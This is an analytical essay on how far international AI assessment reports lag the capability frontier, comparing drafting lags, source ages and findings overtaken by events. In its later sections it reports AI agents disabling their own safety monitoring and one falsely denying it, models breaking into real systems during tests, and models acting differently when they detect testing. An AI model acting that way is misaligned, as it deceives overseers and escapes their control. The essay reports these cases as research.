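Trišović (2026) also found evidence that researchers keep using old models. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* covers 62 models and 108,514 papers that cite them. Scientists' use of a model as a research tool peaked about four years after release for models from 2019, and about a year and a half after release for those from 2023. These times include publication delays, but even a year and a half is much longer than a journal typically takes to handle a paper.

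Bin Tareaf and colleagues go further, concluding that rigorous research is out of date almost entirely because of the models it tests, not because it takes long. In their data, the median randomised trial had tested a model released seven quarters earlier, while the median preprint had tested one released one quarter earlier. But among studies of model families that developers were still updating, trials were no further behind than other studies. The difference was that 62% of trials had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints.

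Their data support this conclusion less firmly than they suggest. The comparison rests on 22 trials, as they acknowledge, and the generous dating makes slow research hard to see. A trial that tested the first GPT-4 and took a year to report is treated as a test of whichever GPT-4 release was newest by then, so it looks quick. A trial that chose GPT-3.5 when it was new and took two years to report counts as a study of a discontinued model, although the choice was sensible at the time. Only test dates could distinguish slow research from the choice of an old model, and four out of five papers don't give them.

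Both causes probably contribute to the lag, and some remedies are cheap. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so researchers can swap in a newer model mid-study. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access to leading models, since teams without that money may test whatever is free.

### AI safety research

Nobody seems to have done a similar audit of AI safety research, the literature that matters most for the international reports' findings on dangerous capabilities. Preprints are a better guide to this literature than medical research, with its trials and slow journals. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) notes that safety research often appears first on preprint servers, and that much of the discussion takes place on online forums that academic reviews leave out.

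In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, the median gap was 2.91 ECI points for preprints and 12.63 for journal articles. The preprint figure is probably too low. Preprints aren't delayed by a journal's publication process, so many of the tests must have taken place less than 180 days before posting, when better models were already available. Still, safety researchers who post preprints are likely to be much closer to the frontier than medical researchers are.

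It is less clear how many studies are released as preprints. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Journal articles were the largest group at 36%, followed by preprints at 31% and conference papers at 28%. But safety cases come from older branches of engineering, and the shares may differ for newer topics.

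*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 97.1% of which appeared at machine-learning and language-processing venues. Only 28 dealt with biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception by models, or methods for controlling models that may be untrustworthy, all of which are central subjects for the international reports. Much of the work on these subjects presumably appears in preprints, system cards and evaluators' publications instead.

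The same data suggest that safety findings go out of date quickly. Almost 94% of the papers rely on automated measurements of models and about 1% study people, so few of the findings are of the kind that, in Iacono's terms, usually lasts longest. 37.6% of the papers analyse the inner workings of models. Outsiders need a model's files to do that, and companies rarely share the files of their best models, so these researchers often have to study weaker ones, however fast they publish.

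Security researchers, whose field overlaps with safety, also have trouble specifying which models their findings apply to. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) describes common errors in the field, including applying a result to untested models and naming a model too vaguely for others to identify it. According to Iacono, *Chasing Shadows* found at least one methodological error in each of the 72 papers it examined.

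Developers can avoid the study lag by testing a model before they release it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that 87% of developers' own evaluations of social impacts came out with the model. The rest came later, and fairness results for GPT-3.5 took a year and a half. Outside evaluators with early access could also publish on release day, but they have limited staff. The research organisation METR warns on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements may come some time after a release and that it skips some models.

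METR also has to design longer tasks before it can measure stronger models, a delay that none of the three audits includes. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeed at almost all of them. Designing longer tasks will probably take more work as models improve.

Two or three months is a reasonable guess for the study lag of a safety preprint that runs an existing test on a public model. This fits the 56 days in Iacono's sample and the one quarter for medical preprints. Studies that need new tasks, human participants or access to a model's inner workings will usually take longer, but nobody has measured how much longer.

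## How long the reports take to write and how old their evidence is

After a study comes out, report writers still have to find it, weigh it and get their text through review. The evidence cut-off is the date after which a report adds no new evidence, and the drafting lag is the time from that date to publication. Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report had a drafting lag of about two months, which is short for an international assessment. Most of their evidence was much older than that at release, because it had already been public for months by the cut-off.

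### From planning to release

The 2026 edition took about a year to produce. Bengio and colleagues say planning ran from February to July 2025, so it began just as governments were receiving the previous edition. The writers then drafted the chapters, and outside specialists commented on early versions. The team combined the chapters into a single draft and sent it to 18 companies, about 30 civil-society organisations, a group of senior researchers and the government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel. The work also included copy-editing and checking the citations.

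The release date depends on diplomatic summits. The 2025 edition had to be ready for the Paris summit that February, and the 2026 edition for a summit in India a year later. Because the summit dates are fixed, the writers would probably have to stop taking in evidence earlier if governments wanted more time to review a draft.

Bengio gives 5 December 2024 as the end of the writing period for the 2025 edition, which came out 55 days later, on 29 January 2025. The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025 and came out on 3 February 2026, 65 days after the end of November. The two intervals are not quite equivalent, because the first starts at the end of writing and the second at the cut-off for evidence. Both dates are also only the latest at which new evidence could be included. A study published in November would be added to a passage finished in August only if the writer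 noticed it and thought it worth revising the text.

### The note about o3

OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model on 20 December 2024, 15 days after the writing period ended. Bengio left the chapters as they were and added a note with a chart of leading models' scores from June 2023 to December 2024 on tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. The chart places o3 at its announcement date and every other model at its release date, because nobody outside OpenAI could yet use o3 freely.

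Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He attributed much of the progress to inference scaling, or giving a model more computing power for each problem. This makes models more expensive to run, but he pointed to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that researchers were bringing the cost down. DeepSeek had released R1 on 20 January, nine days before the note was published, while the report's chapters covered evidence only up to 55 days before publication.

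The note lists the subjects that o3 might affect, including cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use, but doesn't revise the assessments of any of them. Bengio said that there was no information "to confirm nor rule out major novel and/or immediate risks". This was true, but it gave little help to an official who had to make a decision that week.

Because the report covered o3 so quickly, all its results for the model came from OpenAI or from tests arranged with OpenAI. The chart includes FrontierMath, on which Epoch AI later measured a much lower score for the released model than OpenAI had claimed. Reviewers could not have caught this in a normal round of review, since they had no access to the model either. OpenAI is not on the list of companies that reviewed the 2025 edition, though it is on the 2026 list. Including it in 2025 might not have changed much,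 since the writers can use only public information.

### The UN panel's first four months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its Preliminary Report on 1 July, 120 days after its first meeting. The report gives no cut-off date for its evidence. Its newest dated source is an Associated Press story of 1 June about a lawsuit linking a chatbot to a teenager's suicide, so the drafting lag was at most 30 days, half that of the Safety Report.

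The panel used this speed well in places. Its evidence that progress has accelerated includes an Epoch AI analysis from 16 April and METR's time-horizon page as it stood on 8 May. Its account of Claude Mythos Preview relies on documents that Anthropic published on 7 April and on a May blog post by Mozilla. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. A report with the Safety Report's drafting lag could have included Anthropic's announcement but not Mozilla's results.

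The panel had three editors from the United Nations University and nine rapporteurs from UN agencies and departments. It describes no outside review before publication, and it saved time mainly by leaving out that stage. It calls the text a foundation for wider consultation with external experts.

Some of the errors are the kind that outside reviewers usually find. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives the figure as roughly 60%, uses 1940 as the baseline and limits the claim to the United States. A sentence about how hard it is to tell real media from generated media cites a paper on how code-writing models memorise their training data. The only source cited for the claim that AI developers generate 75% of their new code with AI is a blog post by Google's chief executive. These errors do not undermine the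 panel's main conclusions, but a government that wanted to dismiss those conclusions could use the errors to do so.

### What the references consist of

Both bodies describe their work as a synthesis of existing research. Counting the references behind their statements on capabilities shows what kind of research that is. For the 2026 Safety Report, the count covers every work first cited in section 1.2, on current capabilities (numbers 112 to 192 in the reference list). The UN report discusses capabilities in two places, so the count covers every work first cited in the opening of chapter 2 and section 2.1 (numbers 19 to 37) or in section 3.1 (numbers 168 to 173).

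A work counts as a journal article or conference paper if the reference names a journal or conference. Otherwise, its category depends on where it is hosted. Anything on a preprint server or in a university's working-paper series is a preprint, even if a company wrote it, and anything on a company's own site is a company document. Dates come from the reference, its link or its preprint number. A work with only a year is dated 1 July of that year, and the medians exclude two undated works in the UN sample.

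| Type of source | Safety Report 2026 | UN Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints and working papers | 40 | 10 |
| Conference papers | 17 | 3 |
| Journal articles | 11 | 2 |
| Company documents | 8 | 1 |
| Evaluators and research institutes | 5 | 6 |
| Governments and other organisations | 0 | 3 |
| News | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 25 |
| Median date of source | May 2025 | July 2025 |
| Median age at publication | About 9 months | About 12 months |

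Both reports are "literature-based" if literature includes anything made public. Peer-reviewed research makes up about a third of the sources sampled from the Safety Report and about a fifth of those sampled from the UN panel's report. The true shares are somewhat higher because some works cited as preprints also have a peer-reviewed version. The samples contain no news articles, partly because of which sections were chosen, since both reports cite Reuters elsewhere.

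Companies also supply more of the evidence than the eight company documents suggest. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside works that come from AI companies or largely from their staff, and 27 of the 81 have one, so a third of the evidence on what AI can do comes from the industry that sells it. That is hard to avoid when companies have the best access to their own models, but a reader who hears "over 100 independent experts" may not realize how much those experts rely on material from companies.

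The drafting lag accounts for only two of the nine months in the median age of the Safety Report's sources. The typical source was about seven months old at the cut-off, and 31 of the 81 dated from 2024 or earlier. Even among the company documents, half were from 2024.

These ages matter most when an old result supports a present-tense statement. Bengio and colleagues write that a simple pop-up advertisement can derail an AI agent's entire task, citing a preprint from November 2024, and that irrelevant information in a mathematics problem can make models much less accurate, citing one from October 2024. Both statements may still have been true in February 2026, but neither preprint can include results for models released in 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe existing reviews, including their own, as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field".

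The UN report was written faster than the Safety Report, but the median age of its sources is higher. The UN sample is small and mixes very new sources with rather old ones. Eight of its 23 dated works appeared in the six months before publication, compared with 11 of the Safety Report's 81. The older works mostly explain concepts, such as deception by AI models or the risks of many agents interacting, and such explanations need less updating than test scores do.

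The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes its scores almost entirely from web pages that Epoch AI, METR and the data company Scale AI keep updating. It reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The reference for this is dated 2025, but the exam came out in January 2025, so the scores must run to about May 2026. The median age therefore overstates how old the panel's numbers are. The Safety Report also gets recent numbers from Epoch AI's benchmark data, which extend one of its charts to November 2025.

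Linking to live pages is probably the best way to keep a report's numbers current, but it makes the report harder to check. Someone who follows the link a few months later will find different scores, and may be unable to tell whether the panel made a mistake or the page has changed since. Saving a dated copy of each page would solve this with little effort.

### The climate panel's slower review

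The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988, is the usual model for bodies of this kind. *Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis*, the first part of its sixth assessment, covers literature accepted for publication by 31 January 2021 and came out on 9 August that year.

| Report | Evidence cut-off | Publication | Drafting lag |
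|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report 2025 | 5 December 2024 (end of writing) | 29 January 2025 | 55 days |
| Safety Report 2026 | 30 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 65 days |
| UN Preliminary Report | Not stated; 1 June 2026 or later | 1 July 2026 | At most 30 days |
| IPCC physical science report | 31 January 2021 | 9 August 2021 | 190 days |

The 190 days were the last part of a process that took years. More than 200 authors had written successive drafts, and experts and governments had sent in about 78,000 comments, each of which needed a written answer. After the cut-off, the authors finished the last draft and governments commented once more on the summary for policymakers. Delegates then went through the summary line by line until they all approved it.

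This process has two benefits that the AI reports largely lack. Its many readers catch a lot of errors, including wrong dates and misplaced citations. And a government whose delegates have approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as foreign propaganda. Governments do not approve the text of either AI report, so any government can easily disown them.

This delay does little harm in climate science, because the planet has been warming by roughly 0.2 °C per decade, or about 0.01 °C in 190 days. Old climate evidence also stays useful, since a temperature record from 1990 still describes that year accurately and makes the long-term trend clearer. But an AI test result from two years ago describes a product that its developer may no longer sell.

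The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reproduces a chart in which the time horizons measured by METR have doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024. At that pace, the tasks that leading models can complete would become about 38% longer during the 2026 Safety Report's 65-day drafting lag, and about two and a half times as long over the IPCC's 190 days.

Forecasts can go out of date in the same way. In February 2026, the Safety Report said that experts gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030. Five months later, the UN panel put the best FrontierMath score at 88% across the first three difficulty levels. If the Safety Report had a drafting lag like the IPCC's, it would have come out in June with a forecast for 2030 that had more or less come true already.

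A slow review would do less harm to longer-lasting findings, such as those on languages and employment, and governments' agreement on these subjects would also be worth having. But both bodies publish such findings in the same document as the test scores, on the same timetable.

### What a yearly cycle adds

A report keeps ageing after publication until another replaces it. Suppose that readers consult it at random moments between one edition and the next. On average, the time since its evidence cut-off is then

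drafting lag + ½ × interval between editions.

The 2026 edition came out 370 days after the 2025 edition. Over that period, the 2025 edition's cut-off was on average 55 + 185 = 240 days old, or about eight months. By the time the new edition came out, it was 425 days old, or 14 months.

That is the age of the newest evidence a report could contain, and the typical source is older. The 2026 edition's median source was nine months old at release, so if the edition also stays current for a year, that source will average about 15 months old over the year. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its next annual report for May 2027, about ten months after its Preliminary Report. Over those ten months, the Preliminary Report's median source will average about 17 months old, and its newest evidence about six.

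In practice, readers are not spread so evenly. Many officials probably read a report in the weeks around the summit it was written for, so the average overstates the delay for them. It understates the delay for a legislator who drafts a bill in November, or a negotiator who needs an agreed description of the technology at short notice.

By early December 2026, the evidence cut-off of the current Safety Report was a year old. That edition has a table of things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including solving mathematics and science problems that require novel insight. In September, seven months after the edition was published, OpenAI's internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof. The table remains in the 2026 edition, regardless of what the shorter reports between editions add.

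By the same formula, eliminating the 65-day drafting lag would make the evidence about two months fresher for the average reader, but it would mean publishing without final review. Publishing every six months with the same drafting lag would make the evidence three months fresher and keep the review, but it would be much harder work. The 2026 edition took a year from the start of planning to release, so two full editions a year would require either a much shorter process or two overlapping teams drawing on many of the same reviewers.

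## The total gap in months and in capability

Adding up the stages gives the time between a capability existing inside a developer and a government reading about it:

total gap = release interval + study lag + wait until the cut-off + drafting lag + time since publication

The wait until the cut-off is the time between a study's release and the date a report stops taking in evidence. The time since the report's publication ranges from zero for an official who reads it on launch day to about a year for one who reads it just before the next edition.

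### A long route and a short one

A report can cite either an academic study of a capability or the developer's own documentation, such as a system card. A system card normally comes out with the model, so citing it avoids the delay of waiting for a study.

| Stage | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release interval | 35 days | 183 days | Low inferred from GPT-6 Astra; high disclosed for GPT-4 |
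| Study lag (academic route only) | 56 days | 395 days | Measured: Iacono's median ages of the newest model in preprints and in journal articles |
| Wait until the cut-off | 0 days | 210 days | Low assumed; high measured, as the median for sampled sources in the 2026 Safety Report |
| Drafting lag | 30 days | 65 days | Measured, though 30 days is an upper limit for the UN report |
| Time since publication | 0 days | 370 days | Assumed: a reader on launch day, or on the eve of the next edition |
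| Total through an academic study | 121 days | 1,223 days | |
| Total through a developer's document | 65 days | 828 days | |

The academic route therefore takes between 4 and 40 months, and the direct route between 2 and 27. Both extremes are unlikely, because the shortest times occur only if a study or system card appears just before the cut-off and a government reads the report immediately, and the longest only if every stage is slow.

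A more ordinary case might combine the 105 days between the first use of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of Claude Fable 5, another 56 days until a preprint, a seven-month wait, the Safety Report's 65 days of drafting, and a reader who arrives halfway through the year. The total is about 20 months, or 19 if the report cites the developer instead of the preprint. Relying on the developer's own claims shortens the lag by less than two months compared with waiting for a preprint, but by over a year compared with waiting for a journal article.

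The study lag already includes the delay from researchers testing old models, so adding the 10.45-point median gap that Gringras and Salahshoor found would count that delay twice.

The hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview are a rare case in which almost every stage of the lag can be dated. Anthropic published its findings 42 days after its staff began using the model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited them in its Preliminary Report 85 days after that, so the total lag was 127 days for anyone who read the report on 1 July. For a government that first opened it on 6 December, the lag was 285 days, or more than nine months, and more than half of that time passed after 1 July.

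Evaluators' web pages fall between the two routes. According to METR's dated log and the models' release dates, the seven models it first measured between February and May 2026 had been out for 15 to 77 days, with a median of 36. METR says a measurement typically takes at least one or two weeks, partly because staff must check whether the model cheated. When it added Mythos Preview on 8 May, it still had no result for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April.

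### Converting months into capability

At 14 ECI points a year, a gap of *m* months equals 14 × *m*/12 points. If time horizons double every *d* months, the tasks that leading models can complete become 2^(*m*/*d*) times longer over the same period. The table uses the UN report's range of four to seven months for *d*.

| Gap | ECI points | Length of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 1.2 to 1.4 times longer |
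| 6 months | 7 | 1.8 to 2.8 times longer |
| 12 months | 14 | 3.3 to 8 times longer |
| 20 months | 23 | 7 to 32 times longer |

ECI points mean little without known models for comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A one-year gap is about 70% of the difference between those two scores.

Both rates have changed as new data came in. Epoch AI had estimated about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before, and the UN panel printed a version of Epoch AI's chart in July. With data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year and dates the faster trend from the first reasoning models, in September 2024. METR (2026) calculated that time horizons doubled every 196.5 days (6.5 months) over the whole record but every 130.8 days (4.3 months) since 2023, so the fast end of the UN range fits recent models better.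 At the faster rate, the tasks become about seven times longer in a year.

The conversion is reasonable only for short gaps. For the 40-month total, it gives a gap of 47 points and tasks between 50 and 1,000 times longer. Those 40 months also include a slower period, when models without step-by-step reasoning were gaining about 6 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate.

Even a three-month forecast is imprecise. Epoch AI projects a score of 168.8 for 3 December 2026 from its September data, and gives a 90% chance that the next leading model will score between 165.2 and 175.0, a range as wide as eight months of progress.

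METR now warns that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. A model's time horizon also doesn't cleanly separate the tasks it can do from those it can't. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

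A study may also understate what a model could do even at the time of testing, because it didn't let the model use tools or reason at length. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such losses could compound. If a test has nine weaknesses and each leaves 95% of the model's performance, only 63% remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. They acknowledge that real weaknesses interact, so these figures are illustrative rather than measured, but they do suggest that relying on academic studies adds a gap in capability to the delay.

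### Reading both reports on 6 December 2026

On 6 December 2026, the Safety Report was ten months old and the UN panel's report was five months old. The best public score by then was 174, which Epoch AI gave to Claude Fable 5.2 in its newsletter of 11 November. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

| | Safety Report 2026 | UN Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
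| Time since publication | 306 days | 158 days |
| Age of the newest possible evidence | 371 days | At most 188 days |
| Best public model at that point | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 |
| Gap expected at 14 points a year | 14 points | 7 points |
| Actual gap to the best public model | 21 points | 12 points |
| Expected growth in task length | 3.3 to 8.3 times | 1.8 to 2.9 times |

The formula underestimated both gaps by five to seven points, mainly because Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of the range projected from Epoch AI's trend for early November. That high score could be due to chance or the start of another acceleration, and one model isn't enough to tell which. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds data, which can shift comparisons slightly. Still, 21 points is about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

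Those gaps are for the newest evidence each report could contain. The median source in the Safety Report's section on current capabilities dates from May 2025, when the best public model was o3 at 147.1, so a typical passage there trails by about 27 points. Counting the models developers had in-house on 6 December would widen all of these gaps. If internal models advance at the same pace as public ones, which outsiders can't check, a delay of five weeks to six months before release adds between 1 and 7 points.

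The official would also find that Bengio and colleagues put GPT-5 at about 25% on FrontierMath, whereas the UN panel gives a best score of 88%. The panel's figure leaves out the hardest tier, but most of the difference comes from progress between the dates of the two scores.

### What happened to the findings

Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a report can be behind the frontier and still be accurate. A 20-point gap therefore doesn't show that a report is wrong. Checking that requires comparing its statements with what happened next.

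In mathematics, the Safety Report's main negative finding was that AI could not solve problems requiring novel insight. This was probably fair at the report's evidence cutoff, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof contradicted it in September, and AI had proved two other famous conjectures by the end of November.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, with a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Such a construction appears to meet any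 reasonable definition of "novel insight".

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end. This proof is therefore weaker evidence of what AI can do with little human help than the Navier–Stokes proof.

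On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI was automating more of the work but that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. The closest case was an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people made the critical decisions. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. No attacker directed these break-ins, so the earlier statement may still hold as a narrow claim about attackers, but within six months it was out of date as a guide to what AI can do.

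Bengio and colleagues also judged in the same chapter that AI had mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, without creating new kinds, and this finding has held up well. In November, CyberScoop (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September. The centre described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. AI's hacking ability had meanwhile grown substantially. The UN panel reports that the best score on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

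The Safety Report puts software agents' success rate at 50% on tasks of just over two hours. METR added its warning about the 16-hour limit on the same day as its result for Mythos Preview, which suggests that the model was near or above that limit. If so, the task length had grown about sevenfold, and the report's figure was badly out of date three months after publication. The report had also extrapolated from a seven-month doubling time and projected that agents would complete projects lasting several days, with 80% reliability, around 2030. METR released its estimate of faster growth in late January, two months after the report's cut-off and days before its publication.

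Loss of control is harder to score because the central judgement is about something that has not happened. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, and that the warning signs came from laboratory settings, where models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In October, ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that, by OpenAI's account, agents in two recent cases had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. Neither case, as OpenAI described them, was a lasting loss of control, so the central judgement still holds, but the warning signs no longer come only from laboratory tests.

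The same cases support the UN panel's statement that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. According to ABC News, OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation for it.

| Finding | Source | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot solve mathematics problems that need novel insight | Bengio and colleagues, February | Overtaken within 7 months |
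| Nobody has reported a fully autonomous cyberattack | Bengio and colleagues, February | Overtaken as a guide to capability within 6 months |
| AI mainly speeds up existing kinds of cyberattack | Bengio and colleagues, February | Confirmed |
| Agents succeed half the time on tasks of just over two hours | Bengio and colleagues, February | Overtaken within 3 months |
| Signs of AI undermining oversight come from laboratory settings | Bengio and colleagues, February | Partly overtaken within 9 months |
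| Reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking | UN panel, July | Confirmed |

Six findings are too few to estimate a success rate, and the selection favours subjects where a lot happened. But every finding that failed did so before the next yearly edition could correct it.

### Why some findings last

Statements that AI cannot do something are much more likely to become outdated than statements that it can, because a single success refutes them and models rarely lose an ability once developers have found it. Bengio and colleagues' table lists five things that most experts agreed AI could do, such as debugging narrow pieces of code and solving exam-style mathematics problems, and AI can still do all five.

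The same table lists five things that AI could not do. The UN panel's July list of AI's remaining limitations included close equivalents of four of them: long projects, factual accuracy, physical tasks and weaker performance in many languages. It left out the fifth, mathematics that needs novel insight.

Training methods may explain this. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so developers can have a model attempt a huge number of problems and reward its successes. Bengio and colleagues describe this method and note that it is harder to use where answers can't be checked automatically. Housework has no comparable automatic check, and many languages have little text to learn from. A limitation in a field with automatic checking may therefore last only months, while one that depends on scarce data or the physical world will probably last longer.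 Long software projects are closer to mathematics in this respect, and METR's results suggest that models are already getting better at them.

A finding that compares two things can also stay true after the figures behind it are out of date. Models score far higher on tests than they did a year ago, but tests still tend to overstate how useful they are in messy work. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Test scores and usefulness can both rise without closing the gap between them. Control methods can likewise improve without catching up with the systems they are meant to control. A breakthrough could overturn the UN panel's finding, but not as quickly as a mathematical proof can settle a question, because researchers would need time to show that the new method was reliable.

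This mostly agrees with Iacono's ordering of claims by how quickly they go out of date, though a claim's wording matters as well as its subject. The UN panel reports that AI agents beat human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours but do less well on eight-hour tasks. Those results were already old in July, and the panel wrote that they represent "a floor, not a ceiling". Later models may have made the eight-hour comparison obsolete, but the results are still valid as a lower bound on capability.

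## Whether interim updates and thematic briefs shorten the gap

Both bodies publish shorter reports so that governments don't have to wait a year for new evidence. The International AI Safety Report produced two Key Updates in autumn 2025, and the UN panel produced its first thematic brief in September 2026. On the subjects they covered, these reports reached readers months earlier than the next full edition could have. But turning new evidence into text still took several weeks, and the shorter reports could not reduce the delay before that evidence became public.

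### The two Key Updates of 2025

The UK government published the First Key Update on 15 October 2025, 259 days after the January edition. Bengio writes in the foreword that AI moves too quickly for a single yearly publication, because significant changes can happen within months and "sometimes weeks". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argue in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that updates are also needed because people get used to new abilities so fast that they lose their sense of the pace. In January, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were a recent development with uncertain implications. By October, millions of people were using them every day and no longer found them remarkable.

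The update covers capabilities and a few risks. Its figures and those in the article give a rough idea of how far the leading models had advanced since the January edition was finished.

| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | October update |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 5% | About 26% |
| FrontierMath | About 10% | About 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | About 75% | About 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 40% | Over 60% |
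| Length of software tasks completed half the time | About 40 minutes | Over 2 hours |

The FrontierMath row evidently leaves out OpenAI's disputed claim that o3 scored more than 25% in December 2024. An official who had accepted that claim would have concluded that FrontierMath scores had not improved all year.

The October update, published 299 days after OpenAI announced o3, covers four of the five subjects in the January edition's note on the model. It leaves out the fifth, energy use.

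Biological risk probably changed the most. In one study, models outperformed 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, and three leading developers had added safeguards to new models as a precaution. The update still describes the evidence as limited and contested. On cyberattacks, according to the update, leading models' success rate at reproducing real software flaws in one attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025, but models still struggled to carry out a whole attack without human guidance.

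The new evidence on loss of control came from a few studies, mostly in laboratories, in which models behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested. The assessment of jobs stayed almost the same. Many people had started using AI at work, but total employment and wages had barely changed.

The update also has plenty of evidence of what AI did badly. When researchers gave agents 175 office tasks at an imaginary software company, even the best agents finished just 30% of them. But the update doesn't list the statements in the January edition that no longer held, and such a list would have helped an official most. Anyone who had relied on that edition had to compare the two documents line by line.

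The UK government published the other update, by Bengio and 68 others, on 25 November. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio wanted to give decision-makers timely information ahead of the 2026 edition. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers safeguards and risk management. At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best closed models by less than a year, and the gap had shrunk. Attackers who had ten tries could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time, although developers reported a slight improvement. The update provided new facts about what developers were doing, but its writers remained unsure how well it worked.

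### How much time they saved

The newest dated test results in the October update are from August 2025, so they were between 45 and 75 days old at publication. A chart in the November update includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released 57 days earlier. The full editions had drafting lags of 55 and 65 days, so the short reports were hardly any quicker to write. One reason may be that the government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel commented on the updates too. Small errors still got through, such as the caption of the November chart, which gives its range as April 2024 to July 2025 although the chart includes GPT-5, from August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September.

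The updates saved time because readers did not have to wait for the next edition. Without them, the 2025 edition's newest evidence would have been 240 days old on average during its 370 days as the current edition. With the October update, a reader has the January edition for 259 days, with evidence averaging 55 + 259/2 = 184.5 days old. For the remaining 111 days, the reader has the update. If its evidence was 60 days old at release, the average over that period is 60 + 111/2 = 115.5 days. Over the whole year, the average becomes

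(259 × 184.5 + 111 × 115.5) / 370 ≈ 164 days.

The saving of 76 days is larger than the drafting lag of either full edition. An update halfway through the year would have done slightly better, at about 150 days. But the saving applies only to the subjects in the October update. The November update covered different subjects and came out 70 days before the 2026 edition, so it saved less. There was no saving for subjects that neither update covered, such as copyright and energy use.

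### No Key Update since February 2026

As of 6 December 2026, no Key Update had followed the February 2026 edition. According to the Australian government's page for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), last revised on 1 June 2026, two had been published since January 2025. On the previous year's timetable, new updates would have come out around 20 October and 30 November 2026.

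It's unclear why the updates stopped, and the two explanations here are guesses. Bengio has co-chaired the UN panel since March, and the panel's publications may have made another Key Update seem unnecessary. The 2025 updates may also have been partly a by-product of writing the next edition. They shared its two lead writers, and the November update came out five days before the edition's evidence cut-off.

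The project has not updated the 2026 edition, even though AI has changed much faster this year than it did in 2025. The chapter on loss of control, for example, does not cover the summer's incidents, so governments had to turn to the UN panel for information about them.

### From the first sign of trouble to a UN brief

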